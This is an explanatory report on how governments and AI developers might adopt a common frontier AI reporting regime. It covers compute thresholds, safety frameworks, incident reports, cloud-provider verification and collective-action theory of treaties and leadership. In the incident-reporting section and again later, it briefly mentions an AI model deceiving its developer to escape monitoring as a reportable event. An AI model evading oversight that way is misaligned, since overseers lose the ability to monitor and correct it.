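# Getting several governments or AI developers to adopt a common frontier AI reporting regime

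## What a common reporting regime is and who would have to adopt it

A frontier AI reporting regime is a set of rules or pledges on what frontier developers disclose about their models, to whom, when and in what form. A frontier developer is a company that trains a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The regime is common when several independent governments or developers adopt the same one. By December 2026 the European Union and several US states had their own reporting laws. These laws overlap a good deal but do not match, and no body has the authority to replace them all with a single one.

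The case for reporting starts from how little outsiders know. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study requested by California's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) found that the industry had not settled on shared norms of transparency and that outsiders knew too little about matters such as security practices and testing before release. They also wanted governments to collect reports of harm after release, because even a perfectly designed safety policy cannot prevent every bad outcome. Most of the big developers already publish safety documents voluntarily. But in the preamble to Senate Bill 53, passed in September 2025, California's legislators complained that this voluntary reporting was not consistent or sufficient across companies (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). Such inconsistency is a reason for common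 rules as well as disclosure, since readers cannot easily compare companies that report different things.

### What developers report

Frontier AI reporting regimes commonly call for four kinds of information: the computing power used to develop a model, the developer's safety framework, a report at each model's release, and reports of serious incidents.

Computing power can determine which companies a law covers, and it can also be something those companies disclose. It does both in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the computing-power threshold, or of knowing that it will, and to show that the model qualifies. California uses computing power only to determine which developers are covered, and does not require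 them to publish a compute figure.

A safety framework is a developer's published document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The California law requires the developer to explain, among other things, what level of capability it would treat as dangerous, what it does once a model reaches that level, and how it protects the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft. The framework must also cover risks from models that the developer uses only internally. A risk is severe if a model could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage.

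The release report accompanies each new model. Part of it covers routine details, such as the model's intended uses and supported languages. The more informative part summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. California requires this part only from developers with revenues above $500 million a year.

Developers file incident reports when certain events occur, rather than on a schedule. California's list of reportable incidents includes theft of a model's weights that leads to injury or death. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and raises the risk of catastrophe. The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

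Who receives these documents matters nearly as much as what they contain, because two regimes can require nearly the same documents and leave the public knowing different amounts. Under California's rules, developers publish their frameworks and release reports on their websites, but incident reports go to a state emergency office and are exempt from public-records requests. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* list a similar set of documents (threshold notifications, incident reports, a safety framework, a report on each model), but developers send them to the Commission's AI Office through a confidential platform.

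### How to count training compute

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication. Training compute is the number of these steps used to train a model, and a compute threshold is the number above which a reporting duty applies. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros). The US state laws use 10^26, ten times as much.

Nobody counts the steps one by one. For a large language model of the standard "dense" design, in which every part of the model works on every piece of text, the European Commission (2025), in its detailed guidance to developers, gives this approximation:

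training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words that it learns from. The six stands for roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameters should change. Take an invented model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

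This is more than three times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the American one. The developer would have to notify the Commission about the model but would have no obligations to California for it.

The Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, each chip's peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. One of its worked examples uses Nvidia H100s, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, running at half that speed. At that rate, the invented model would take about 20 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips running for six weeks.

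Two honest developers could still calculate different computing totals for the same work. When a company has one model write training text for another, the Commission counts the computing used to produce the text, including samples the company threw away, unless the text is publicly accessible. It leaves out safety testing, failed experiments and the original training of a larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learns. California's definition covers the original training run plus later fine-tuning and other material changes, but has no rule on machine-written text. The Commission also tolerates a 30% error in the estimate, which could put a borderline model on either side of the threshold. To have a common threshold in practice, adopters would have to agree on how to count computing as well as on the number.

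Fixed numbers also go out of date. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to raising it although experts and EU governments had urged an update. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission can raise the threshold without a new law, but the text still set it at 10^25 as of July 2026. In November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed American cutoff at the same level. He put the leading models at roughly 10^27 and warned of costs for smaller developers (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). If his figure is about right, the leading models are far above both 10^25 and 10^26, and the choice between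 those thresholds mostly determines how many smaller companies have to report. Bommasani and colleagues called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary", and advised lawmakers to leave room for changing both the measure and the number.

### Who can do the reporting

The developer is the obvious party to do the reporting, since only it has the test results and knows its own procedures, but it also has reasons to slant its reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examined the EU's rules, the United States' former federal rules and Britain's voluntary testing arrangements, and found no independent technical way to check compute figures in any of them.

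Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, could do part of that check. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a scheme modeled on the requirement that banks establish who their clients are. A provider would verify the identity of any customer buying computing power above a set amount, keep records, and report to the government any customer who fits a high-risk profile. Providers already track chip-hours for billing, and the hardware formula converts chip-hours into total operations.

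Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, worked out what a cloud provider can learn without looking at a customer's code or data. The provider can measure how much compute a job used and can probably tell whether the job was training a large model or running a finished one. It cannot tell what kind of data went into the training or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. A provider could therefore support or contradict a developer's compute figure, but the developer would still have to supply the safety framework and the test results.

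Even the compute check has weaknesses. Some frontier developers own their data centres, so the provider and the developer are the same company. Heim and colleagues would require such companies to keep records of their internal use. A customer might also split one training run among several providers, none of which would see the whole. Ansari cites software that identified AI training jobs with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. A developer facing checks in one country can also train in another. For this reason, Heim and colleagues thought the success of their scheme depended on several countries adopting it. Egan and Heim wanted consistent international standards partly so that American providers would not lose business by going first.

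### Who can adopt a regime, and who has to agree

An adopter is a government or developer that takes on the common regime. It may be a US state, and California, New York and Illinois already have their own laws. It may also be a national government, although Tam's *United States* notes that several bipartisan proposals in Congress had not become law as of November 2026. The EU can legislate for all its member countries. A company can adopt a regime by publishing reports voluntarily or by signing a pledge with its competitors.

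Some arrangements are partly mandatory and partly voluntary. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. A company that does not sign the code still has those duties, and must tell the AI Office how it plans to meet them instead.

These cases differ in whose agreement they need. Within one jurisdiction, a valid decision binds even those who opposed it, so a developer that lobbied against California's law has to file the same reports as one that supported it. Among independent parties, each must consent for itself, even if a majority already agrees. California cannot legislate for Texas, the EU cannot legislate for Japan, and OpenAI cannot sign a pledge on Google's behalf.

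Governments have more power over foreign companies than over foreign governments, because they can set conditions for access to their markets. The EU's duties apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it trained the model. American developers can therefore owe reports to the EU even if the US government has not adopted the same rules.

Executive Order 14110 is a clear example of a decision made within one jurisdiction. President Joe Biden signed it on 30 October 2023. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from AI companies under the Defense Production Act, a statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The reports were to cover planned and current training of powerful models, the ownership and protection of model weights, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to make a model behave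 dangerously (Federal Register, 2023).

Until the Secretary set other conditions, the duty applied to any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Anyone who acquired or owned a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. A cluster counted as large if its machines were in one data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. About 100,000 H100 chips would reach that speed. Running at half their peak, they would perform 10^26 operations in about 23 days. Biden also told the Secretary to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines, which is close to what Egan and Heim had suggested.

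The order needed no developer's consent, and a president could revoke it alone. President Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among the 78 orders and memoranda he cancelled. Compute reporting to the federal government had lasted less than fifteen months. The revocation had no legal effect on other jurisdictions' rules. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply that August, and in September California enacted its law with the same 10^26 figure and the same wording, "integer or floating-point operations", as the revoked order. A regime that depends on many separate decisions is harder to set up, but no single adopter can repeal all of it.

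If every party has to consent, adoption depends on what leads each one to agree. Collective-action theory, the study of when groups manage to act in their shared interest, suggests three influences. A government or developer may free-ride, benefiting from whatever safety the others' reporting brings while avoiding the burden of its own. Enactment rules, which decide when a regime becomes binding and on whom, may change that incentive, for instance by delaying the regime until enough parties have joined. And a leader may take on the work of drafting the rules and persuading the others. The evidence on how much each influence matters is uneven. Theory and formal models of AI competition show what follows from stated assumptions, which may not fit real governments. Laboratory experiments test how real people act in simplified versions of the choice, usually for small sums of money. Earlier treaties,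 state laws and industry schemes provide long records from other fields. The record for AI is short, running to December 2026, and shows which US states, developers and national governments adopted shared rules and which held back.

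## Theory: free-riding, coordination and leaders

The American economist Mancur Olson set out the standard problem of collective-action theory in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that self-interest does not necessarily lead people who share an interest to organise to pursue it, contrary to what scholars of politics commonly assumed at the time. In large groups, self-interest usually discourages them from organising, so members may do nothing even when they agree completely on a goal and how to reach it.

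### Why a shared interest may not be enough

Olson began with a market of many small producers. All of them would gain from a higher price, and they could raise it by producing less. But a producer who cuts output alone loses sales and barely moves the price, so each one keeps producing and the price falls. Olson then supposed that the same producers want the government to prop up the price. For that they need a lobbying organisation, which takes time and money. Each producer receives the same tiny fraction of whatever the lobby wins, whether or not they contribute. Olson concluded that rational, self-interested producers would not voluntarily support the lobby, even if they were sure that the policy would help them.

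A public good is a benefit that everyone in a group enjoys whether or not they helped to provide it. Olson always defines public goods relative to a particular group, so a tariff is a public good for the industry it protects even though it burdens that industry's customers. Any goal that a group shares is a public good for that group, because once it is achieved, no member can be excluded from the benefit. Each member can therefore free-ride by waiting for the others to provide it.

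Olson argued that a member of a large organisation need not fear that others will stop contributing if he does, because no one will notice one missing contribution. He also pointed out that no major modern state has financed itself through voluntary payments, even though states can draw on patriotism, ideology and the usefulness of law and order. This is good evidence that voluntary payments cannot fund a whole state budget, but weaker evidence that people would give nothing at all, which the strict version of the argument predicts.

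### Small groups and dominant members

Some groups do act, and Olson worked out a condition for it. Let V be the value of the public good to the whole group, C its total cost, and F the fraction of the value that goes to one member. That member gains by paying for the good alone if

F > C / V

Suppose a good costs 20 and is worth 100 to a group. A member who receives more than a fifth of that value will pay for the good even if nobody else helps. Any one of four equal members would pay, because each receives 25, but none of a hundred equal members would, because each receives only 1. If one member of the hundred instead receives 30, that member will pay and the group will get the good.

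A group with a dominant member probably gets too little of the collective good. The dominant member stops spending when the next unit would cost more than its own benefit from it, regardless of the benefit to others. The other members already have more than they would have bought themselves, so they add nothing. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he regretted the word's moral overtones.

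Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would pay for the whole good itself. A "latent" group is so large that no member's contribution makes a noticeable difference to any other, and it gets nothing unless someone separately rewards members for contributing or penalises them for not contributing. In between are groups in which nobody would pay for the whole good but everybody can see who is paying. Olson did not predict whether members of these groups would reach an agreement. They would need some organisation to do so, and the cost of organising rises with the number of members.

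His evidence on group size was weak. He cited a study by John James of committees and similar bodies. At one bank in the study, subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members, and those that did not averaged 14. But people who set up committees may keep them small when they want decisions, so the finding is poor evidence about free-riding.

Most of the groups that matter for AI reporting are of intermediate size, and Olson's theory leaves open whether such groups will cooperate. Only a few companies train frontier models, and they watch one another closely. The governments that might regulate them are more numerous, but each can easily see what California or the EU has done. Olson's theory does predict that the parties with the most at stake will move first and do more than their share. Early adoption by jurisdictions with little at stake and no outside inducement would be evidence against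 the theory.

### Selective incentives

A group without a dominant member can still act if its members face selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that reach a party only because it joined or stayed out. The shared benefit cannot motivate a party to join, because the party receives it either way. By Olson's definition, the incentive must also be worth more to the party than its share of the cost. Taxes and compulsory union membership are coercive selective incentives. Olson thought that the big voluntary lobbies survived on rewards. In his account, people join for services that only members can get, and their dues finance the lobbying as a by-product.

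An AI developer might adopt a reporting regime to get government contracts or some protection from lawsuits. A deference clause, which lets an authority accept compliance with another authority's equivalent rule as compliance with its own, would also be an incentive if it spared adopters a second set of reports. A government might adopt the regime to give its companies easier access to a foreign market. If selective incentives like these explain adoption, parties should join when a reward becomes available and gradually leave when it ends. Parties that join without the prospect of such a reward, and keep reporting when it becomes awkward, must have some other motive.

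Within one jurisdiction, a legislature can prevent developers from free-riding by fining those that don't comply. But the campaign to pass such a law is also a public good, so it has a free-rider problem of its own. Millions of people might each benefit slightly from better information about AI risk, while a few companies would bear the cost of producing it. Olson would expect the companies to organise more easily. A reporting law passed despite their united opposition would be hard to explain with his theory without knowing who had paid for the campaign and why.

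### Large and small allies

The clearest application to governments is *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966), published a year after Olson's book. Olson and Zeckhauser asked why small NATO members spent a smaller share of their incomes on defence than large ones, although the European members were nearer the front line than the United States and less able to defend themselves alone.

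They imagined two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Each buys defence until another unit costs more than it is worth to that country. Alone, Big Atlantis buys a lot and Little Atlantis a little. As allies, each also benefits from what the other buys. Big Atlantis cuts its spending slightly because it now has its ally's forces as well. Little Atlantis already has more protection than it would have paid for, so it cuts its spending too. Eventually Big Atlantis supplies everything. This simple version overstates Little Atlantis's free-riding, because free protection leaves it better off and it will spend some of the saving on defence. The small ally therefore usually contributes something, but less than its share of the benefit.

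"An Economic Theory of Alliances" tested the prediction on 14 NATO members, using 1964 figures. The United States spent 9% of its national product on defence and Luxembourg 1.7%. Across all 14, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the percentage spent was 0.49, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. The result was statistically significant but depends heavily on a few countries. Recalculated from the same figures, the correlation drops to 0.19 without the United States and Luxembourg, and rises to 0.73 if only Portugal is left out.

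Portugal is an exception. It had the second-smallest economy of the 14 but the second-highest rate of spending, 7.7%. Olson and Zeckhauser used its war against an independence movement in Angola as their example of a military benefit that a country keeps for itself. Such private benefits raise a country's contribution, and the alliance gains from the extra forces. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that allies who distrust one another may contribute more than allies who do not. Later economists developed the idea of private benefits into the "joint product" model, one of the two main models that Sandler reviewed in *The Economic Theory of Alliances* (1993).

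Governments that collect AI reports also get private benefits. Because California and the EU keep some of the reports they receive confidential, a government that relies on their rules sees only what developers publish. This gives each government a reason to require reports even if it ignores the benefit to everyone else, which weakens the free-rider problem. But it also encourages each government to set up its own reporting channel, which may lead to many regimes with different forms.

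Olson and Zeckhauser also explained that a large member cannot easily pressure small ones into contributing by threatening to cut its own contribution, because it would suffer most if it carried out the threat. Similarly, the EU could hardly induce another government to adopt reporting rules by threatening to repeal its own, so it would need some other penalty or reward.

### Agreements that no member gains by leaving

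Governments can also negotiate, and a treaty lets them jointly agree to steps that would be against each one's interest to take alone. But no court can force a government to join a treaty, and few can make it stay. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, therefore looked for agreements that hold together without outside enforcement. According to McEvoy and Stranlund (2006), in *Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements*, an agreement is self-enforcing if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. They trace the idea to 1983 work on price-fixing cartels.

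An invented example illustrates these conditions. Ten identical parties each decide whether to adopt a reporting regime. Each adoption gives every party, including the adopter, a benefit of 1 and places a burden of 4.5 on the adopter. A party that adopts alone ends up 3.5 worse off. If all ten adopt, each gets a benefit of 10 and ends up 5.5 better off. But whatever the others do, each party is 3.5 better off not adopting. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma, in which everyone has a reason to hold back even though all are worse off when everyone does.

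If any group of parties can decide together, a group of four would not adopt, because each member would get 4 and give up 4.5. Five is the smallest group that gains by adopting. Each member gets 5 and gives up 4.5, for a net gain of 0.5. The five outsiders each get 5 and give up nothing.

The group of five stays together because every member is needed. If one left, the other four would each lose 0.5 by continuing, so they would stop, and the one that left would get nothing instead of 0.5. A sixth party has no reason to join, because it already gets 5 outside the group and would get only 1.5 inside. With five members, the ten parties together gain 27.5, half of the 55 they would gain if everyone adopted.

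*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) explains why the members of a ten-party agreement can't keep one another in by threatening to abandon it if anyone leaves. If one party leaves, the other nine gain 4.5 each by carrying on and nothing by stopping. They would therefore carry on, and the party thinking of leaving knows this. Barrett found the same limit when the parties meet repeatedly, provided that they can renegotiate after someone defects. With the payoffs used here, his formula allows full adoption in a group of up to five, so ten are too many.

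His more discouraging result is that wide agreements tend to form when they achieve little. If the cost of adoption in the example rises to 8.5, the stable group grows to nine, because members gain only when there are at least nine of them. But full adoption would be worth only 15 to the ten parties together. If the cost falls to 1.5, full adoption would be worth 85, yet the stable group has two members and produces a total gain of 17. A long list of signatories is therefore poor evidence of success, since they may have agreed to very little.

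The example also treats adoption as all or nothing. In a chapter on environmental treaties, FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, presents a model of Barrett's in which ten countries choose both whether to join an agreement and how much to cut pollution. Members make deeper cuts as their number grows, which makes leaving more tempting. Only three countries join, raising total net benefits from 38,000 to 57,200, compared with 200,000 under full cooperation. A demanding reporting regime might face the same problem, and governments could respond by asking developers for less.

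These models leave out a great deal. They assume identical parties, but the EU and Vermont are not identical. They also don't explain which parties join, since every party would rather be an outsider collecting 5 than a member collecting 0.5. FAO suggests that differences between countries help settle this, because those that gain most have the strongest reason to join. In the ten-party example, a party that valued each adoption at 5 would gain 0.5 by adopting alone, much like Big Atlantis.

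Governments and developers may also join an agreement and then not comply. Barrett argued in 1998 that an agreement strong enough to keep members from leaving will also make them comply at no extra cost. McEvoy and Stranlund replied that this holds only if members can see who is cheating. That is a serious problem for AI reporting, because Ansari found that regulators have no independent technical way to check compute figures. If members pay for an inspectorate with the power to fine cheats, some agreements are no longer worthwhile, and the rest need more members to cover the expense. If inspection raised the cost in the example from 4.5 to 5.5, the stable group would grow from five members to six.

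If this kind of free-riding is occurring, adoption would stall at a partial group whose members gain from the regime, while outsiders read the published reports and decline to join. If a key member left, the others might leave too. If outsiders kept joining when only the number of members had changed, the model would be wrong about their costs or motives.

### When each adopter lowers the cost for the next

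The most important assumption is that the cost of adoption stays at 4.5 however many others adopt. A developer that has written one safety framework may be able to send it to several regulators, and a government can copy a definition that another has already drafted and defended. Suppose instead that each other adopter cuts the cost by 0.5. The cost is still 4.5 for a lone adopter, but it falls to zero with nine others.

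Whether a party gains by adopting now depends on how many others have adopted. Adopting adds 1 to its own benefit. If seven others have already adopted, adopting costs the party 1, so it breaks even. If eight have, the cost falls to 0.5, and the party gains by adopting even if it cares only about itself. The table compares this case with the original one.

| Number adopting | Each adopter's gain, cost fixed at 4.5 | Each adopter's gain, cost falling by 0.5 | Its gain if it left and the rest stayed |
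|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.5 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 4 | 5 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 7 | 7 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 8.5 | 8 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 10 | 9 |

If the cost of adopting is fixed, a party does better by leaving in every row, unless its departure would break up the group. If the cost falls as more parties adopt, staying is better once there are nine or more adopters. When each party decides separately, two outcomes can last: nobody adopts, or everybody does. The task is to reach the tipping point, after which the remaining parties will join out of self-interest.

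The parties can still get stuck on the way there. Four of them would gain 1 each by adopting together, so a small agreement might form. A fifth party would get 2.5 by joining and 4 by staying out, so it stays out. But if four outsiders joined at the same time, each would get 7 instead of 4, and the last two would then follow on their own. Someone therefore has to get four outsiders to join together, though no party has to make a sacrifice.

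In a coordination problem, each party wants to do what the others do, but they have to agree on an option. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett (2000) warns against treating every international problem this way, because countries can often settle coordination problems without enforcement but cannot settle a prisoners' dilemma without it. He adds that one treaty can contain both problems. If members restrict trade with outsiders, a country may want to join once enough others have, even though it would still like to avoid the work the treaty requires.

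The pace of adoption should help distinguish the two forms. In the falling-cost form, adoption is slow and then fast, late adopters copy existing text, and few leave once the regime is widespread. In the fixed-cost form, staying out becomes more attractive as membership grows. Copying alone is weak evidence for the falling-cost form, since a legislature may borrow wording to save staff time, with no interest in helping developers.

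### Evidence about risk and agreement on forms

AI reporting has features of both problems. Evidence about risk is the part that most resembles a public good. If a developer reports that its model deceived the people monitoring it, or publishes test results showing a dangerous capability, other companies can check their own models and governments everywhere can prepare, including those that don't require reports themselves. The reporting company pays for the testing and the staff, and may embarrass itself or reveal something useful to a competitor. The government that requires the reports pays for enforcement and faces lobbying. Companies and governments therefore each have a reason to hope that others will produce the evidence.

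Agreeing on a format for the reports is closer to a coordination problem. A developer would rather fill in one form than four, meet one deadline after an incident, and calculate training compute by one method. A common format makes existing evidence easier to supply and compare, though it produces no new evidence, and it saves more work as more regulators accept the same document.

Even here the parties may prefer different options. A regulator that wants wide coverage would prefer everyone to settle on the EU's lower compute threshold, while smaller developers would prefer the higher American one. Both sides may think that either threshold, used everywhere, is better than having two, and still hold out for their own, so agreement can fail without any free-riding.

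When another government accepts the same form, the developer saves money directly. The government saves some drafting but still has to pass a law, hire staff and read the reports. The tipping form of the example therefore describes developers better than governments, unless governments give heavy weight to the burden on companies. A developer already reporting to Brussels and Sacramento might gladly use the same document in a third place, but the legislature there may still have no reason to ask for it.

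Olson also distinguished alliances from price-fixing cartels. An alliance usually welcomes new members, because protecting one country does not use up another's protection. A cartel may need every firm in the market to join, because a firm that stays out can take the members' customers. Evidence about AI risk is like protection in that sharing it does not use it up, but the companies that supply it also compete for customers. If reporting slows a company's releases, one rival outside the regime could take enough business to break up a voluntary pledge. Researchers have studied this pressure using formal models of AI competition. A law that applies to everyone selling in a market largely removes the pressure there.

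Free-riding is probably the obstacle if companies and governments readily agree on definitions and templates but keep cutting what the reports must contain. The obstacle is coordination if each already requires much the same information but they cannot agree on a threshold or a deadline.

### Leaders who profit from organising

Several writers answered Olson by pointing out that groups have leaders. In their 1971 book *Political Leadership and Collective Goods*, Norman Frohlich, Joe Oppenheimer and Oran Young treated leaders as entrepreneurs who supply a public good when they stand to profit. Leaders collect resources from the group, such as contributions or taxes, and keep whatever is left after supplying the good. Their profit may also be office or influence rather than money.

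In an appendix added to his book that year, Olson accepted much of this, though he thought the three authors had made some significant errors. Even small groups often fail to reach a bargain that would benefit everyone, because members hold out for better terms and delay is costly. A leader whom the others trust or fear can save time, guess who is bluffing and propose a division of the costs that leaves each member better off. Some gain will often be left over for the leader. In the tipping example, an organiser who brought in all ten parties could charge each of them 2 and still leave each 8 better off than if nobody had adopted.

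However, the parties might not pay the organiser, because each would prefer the other nine to do it. Leadership is therefore itself a public good. The usual answer is that leaders take a reward that the group cannot withhold. Olson discussed the economist Richard Wagner's suggestion that politicians looking for votes may take up the cause of people who have never organised. A legislator who sponsors an AI reporting bill gets publicity whether or not its beneficiaries contribute. A foundation might pay an advocacy group for similar work because its donors care about the result, although this departs from Olson's assumption that everyone is self-interested.

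Olson conceded much less for large groups. A leader cannot talk thousands of people into contributing voluntarily when each contribution makes no visible difference. He described the successful organiser of a large group as "above all an innovator with selective incentives", someone who finds a reward or penalty that makes joining worthwhile. A leader in the fixed-cost example would also need such an incentive. Persuasion might bring in the five parties that gain by acting together, but to hold all ten, the leader would have to make staying out worse by more than 3.5. Barrett argued in 1998 that full cooperation takes "more than negotiation acumen, more than leadership", because it also depends on whether the payoffs make threats against defectors credible.

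Leadership should therefore matter most where the parties would all gain by moving together and need someone to arrange it.

Young later distinguished three kinds of leader in his 1991 article *Political Leadership and Regime Formation*. A structural leader turns power into bargaining leverage, an entrepreneurial leader frames the issues and brokers a deal, and an intellectual leader changes how the negotiators think about the problem. In AI reporting, the EU would be a structural leader if it used access to its market to win agreement on its rules. A legislator who persuaded colleagues in other states to introduce the same bill would be an entrepreneurial leader. The researchers who first convinced governments to use training compute as a threshold may have been intellectual leaders without attending any negotiations. Young thought that much of regime building happens through the interaction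 of these kinds of leader.

The categories are useful, but they make it easy to find a leader after the fact. Almost every successful agreement has a sponsor to credit, and able organisers tend to choose causes that already look promising. Better evidence would come from failed attempts and from pairs of similar cases, one with an active organiser and one without. Leadership explains little if skilled, well-funded organisers regularly fail where the parties' interests conflict and agreements regularly form without them where interests coincide.

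### Whether governments need an outside organiser

In his 1999 article *A New Statecraft?*, the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik argued that scholars had given officials of international bodies, chiefly the European Commission, far too much credit for shaping major agreements by proposing ideas, mediating and rallying support. He asked what these officials could offer that governments lacked. A government with a strong interest in an agreement has its own diplomats, lawyers and technical staff, and can draft a proposal itself.

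He examined five major negotiations in the history of the European Community, the forerunner of the EU. In most of them, he found that governments had acted as their own entrepreneurs and that the officials' efforts were redundant or futile. The clearest exception was the Single European Act of 1986, which prepared the way for the single market. He argued that interests within and across the member countries were poorly organised, and that the officials helped by solving this collective-action problem, which governments had not solved themselves.

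One reply is that Moravcsik was criticising a narrower idea than leadership in general. Young's entrepreneurial leader need not work for an international body and can be a national delegate who brokers a deal, so evidence that governments did their own brokering can support Young's theory. This reply answers the objection but weakens the theory, because if a leader can be anyone who takes an active part, it is hard to imagine an agreement without one.

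Jonas Tallberg made a stronger reply in his 2010 article *The Power of the Chair*. Governments in a negotiation hide how far they will compromise, because revealing it would weaken their position. They may confide in the chair, who can then see a possible agreement that none of them can see alone. Tallberg found chairs playing this part in European, trade and environmental negotiations. A well-staffed ministry cannot simply replace the chair, because its expertise does not include knowledge of the other side's limits.

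Moravcsik's cases also involved wealthy governments that had negotiated with one another for years. His argument is strongest for the European Commission or a large national government, which can hire AI specialists and write its own rules. It is weaker for a part-time state legislature with few staff and no frontier developer to consult. An outside group that brings such a legislature a draft bill and expert witnesses may be providing help it could not easily get elsewhere.

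Dated drafts would help to show whether an outside organiser was needed in a particular case. If a government had circulated the main terms before the organiser got involved, the organiser was probably redundant, however prominent it later became. If the adopted text follows the organiser's draft on points that no government had raised, and similar governments that the organiser never approached did nothing, Moravcsik's objection fails in that case.

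## Theory: how enactment rules change the incentive to join

In the ten-party example, each adoption costs the adopter 4.5 and gives every party a benefit of 1. Only five parties adopt when each decides for itself. An enactment rule can raise the number of adopters without changing anyone's costs or benefits, because it determines how many parties have to agree and how their agreement affects the rest.

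A voting rule sets how many parties must agree before everyone has to comply. If the ten parties belonged to one body that decided by simple majority, six votes would bind all ten and leave each 5.5 better off. All ten would have reason to vote yes, since no party could stay outside and benefit without complying. A two-thirds rule needs seven votes, and unanimity needs ten. As the requirement rises, fewer parties can block the regime: five under simple majority, four under two-thirds and one under unanimity.

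Ratification is a government's formal consent to a treaty, and it binds only that government. Under a participation threshold, no party that has ratified has to comply until a stated number or share of parties has also ratified. Under tacit acceptance, a rule binds every party that does not object by a deadline.

### Veto players within one jurisdiction

Few jurisdictions make law by a single vote. A bill may have to pass two chambers and then go to a governor or president who can reject it. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, calls each of these a veto player, a person or body whose agreement is needed to change policy. Parties in a coalition government can be veto players too.

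Tsebelis calls the set of proposals that could defeat an existing policy its "winset", and the larger the winset, the more easily the policy can change. In an invented example, strictness runs from 0 (no reporting law) to 10. One chamber would like a law at 6, the other at 4 and the governor at 1, and each prefers laws closer to its ideal. The first chamber would therefore take any law on the scale over none, the second any law below 8, and the governor only a law below 2. Any law that passes will be weaker than 2, although both chambers want a much stricter one. If the chambers have enough votes to override the governor, any law below 8 could pass.

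Tsebelis argues that policy is harder to change when there are more veto players, when their preferences differ more, and when each is more united internally. He illustrates the effect of unity with three legislators who decide two budgets by majority vote. Unless their preferences lie on a straight line, then whatever the existing pair of budgets, a majority will prefer some other pair. A chamber divided over both the compute threshold and the deadline for incident reports might likewise have majorities for many different combinations of the two.

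When one person decides, policy follows that person's preferences and changes when someone else takes over, as happened with Executive Order 14110. A statute that needs two chambers and a governor is harder both to pass and to repeal.

Veto players also complicate the evidence on free-riding. A governor who rejects a reporting bill that both chambers passed may want a weaker law, or no such law in any state, rather than a chance to rely on other states' reports.

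### How a participation threshold works

Now suppose that the ten parties are independent governments and that their treaty takes effect only once eight have ratified it. If seven have ratified, the next government decides whether the regime exists. It gains 3.5 if it ratifies (a benefit of 8 minus a cost of 4.5) and nothing if it refuses. That government is "pivotal", as are the other seven, because the regime would fail if any one of the eight stayed out. The two outsiders get 8 each at no cost. Together the ten parties gain 44, compared with 27.5 when there is no threshold.

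A ninth government would not join, because it already gets 8 by staying out and would get 4.5 by joining. A threshold of eight therefore tends to produce exactly eight members. With a threshold of ten, any government that stays out prevents the regime from taking effect. If all ten join, each gains 5.5, for a total of 55.

If all ten parties must ratify, none can gain by holding out. When eight are enough, every party would like to be one of the two outsiders, and if three hold out in the hope that someone else will give way, the regime never starts. Ratifying is also safe under the higher threshold, because a party that ratifies takes on no burden unless all the others ratify too. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025), a study of treaty ratification, presents thresholds as a response to uncertainty about whether other states will cooperate.

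But a high threshold makes a treaty less likely to take effect, because a government may sign it and then fail to get it through its own legislature. If each of the ten has a 10% chance of failing at home, independently of the others, a treaty that needs all ten takes effect only 35% of the time and is worth about 19 to the parties on average. One that needs eight takes effect 93% of the time and is worth about 41, provided that an outsider steps in whenever a signatory drops out. Kohnz (2006) bases her analysis on this trade-off in *Ratification quotas in international agreements*. She notes that most real treaties require far fewer than all signatories to ratify. The International Criminal Court needed 60 ratifications from 139 signatories. The whaling convention needed six from 14, but five of the six had to be particular countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union.

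### Whether anyone believes the threat

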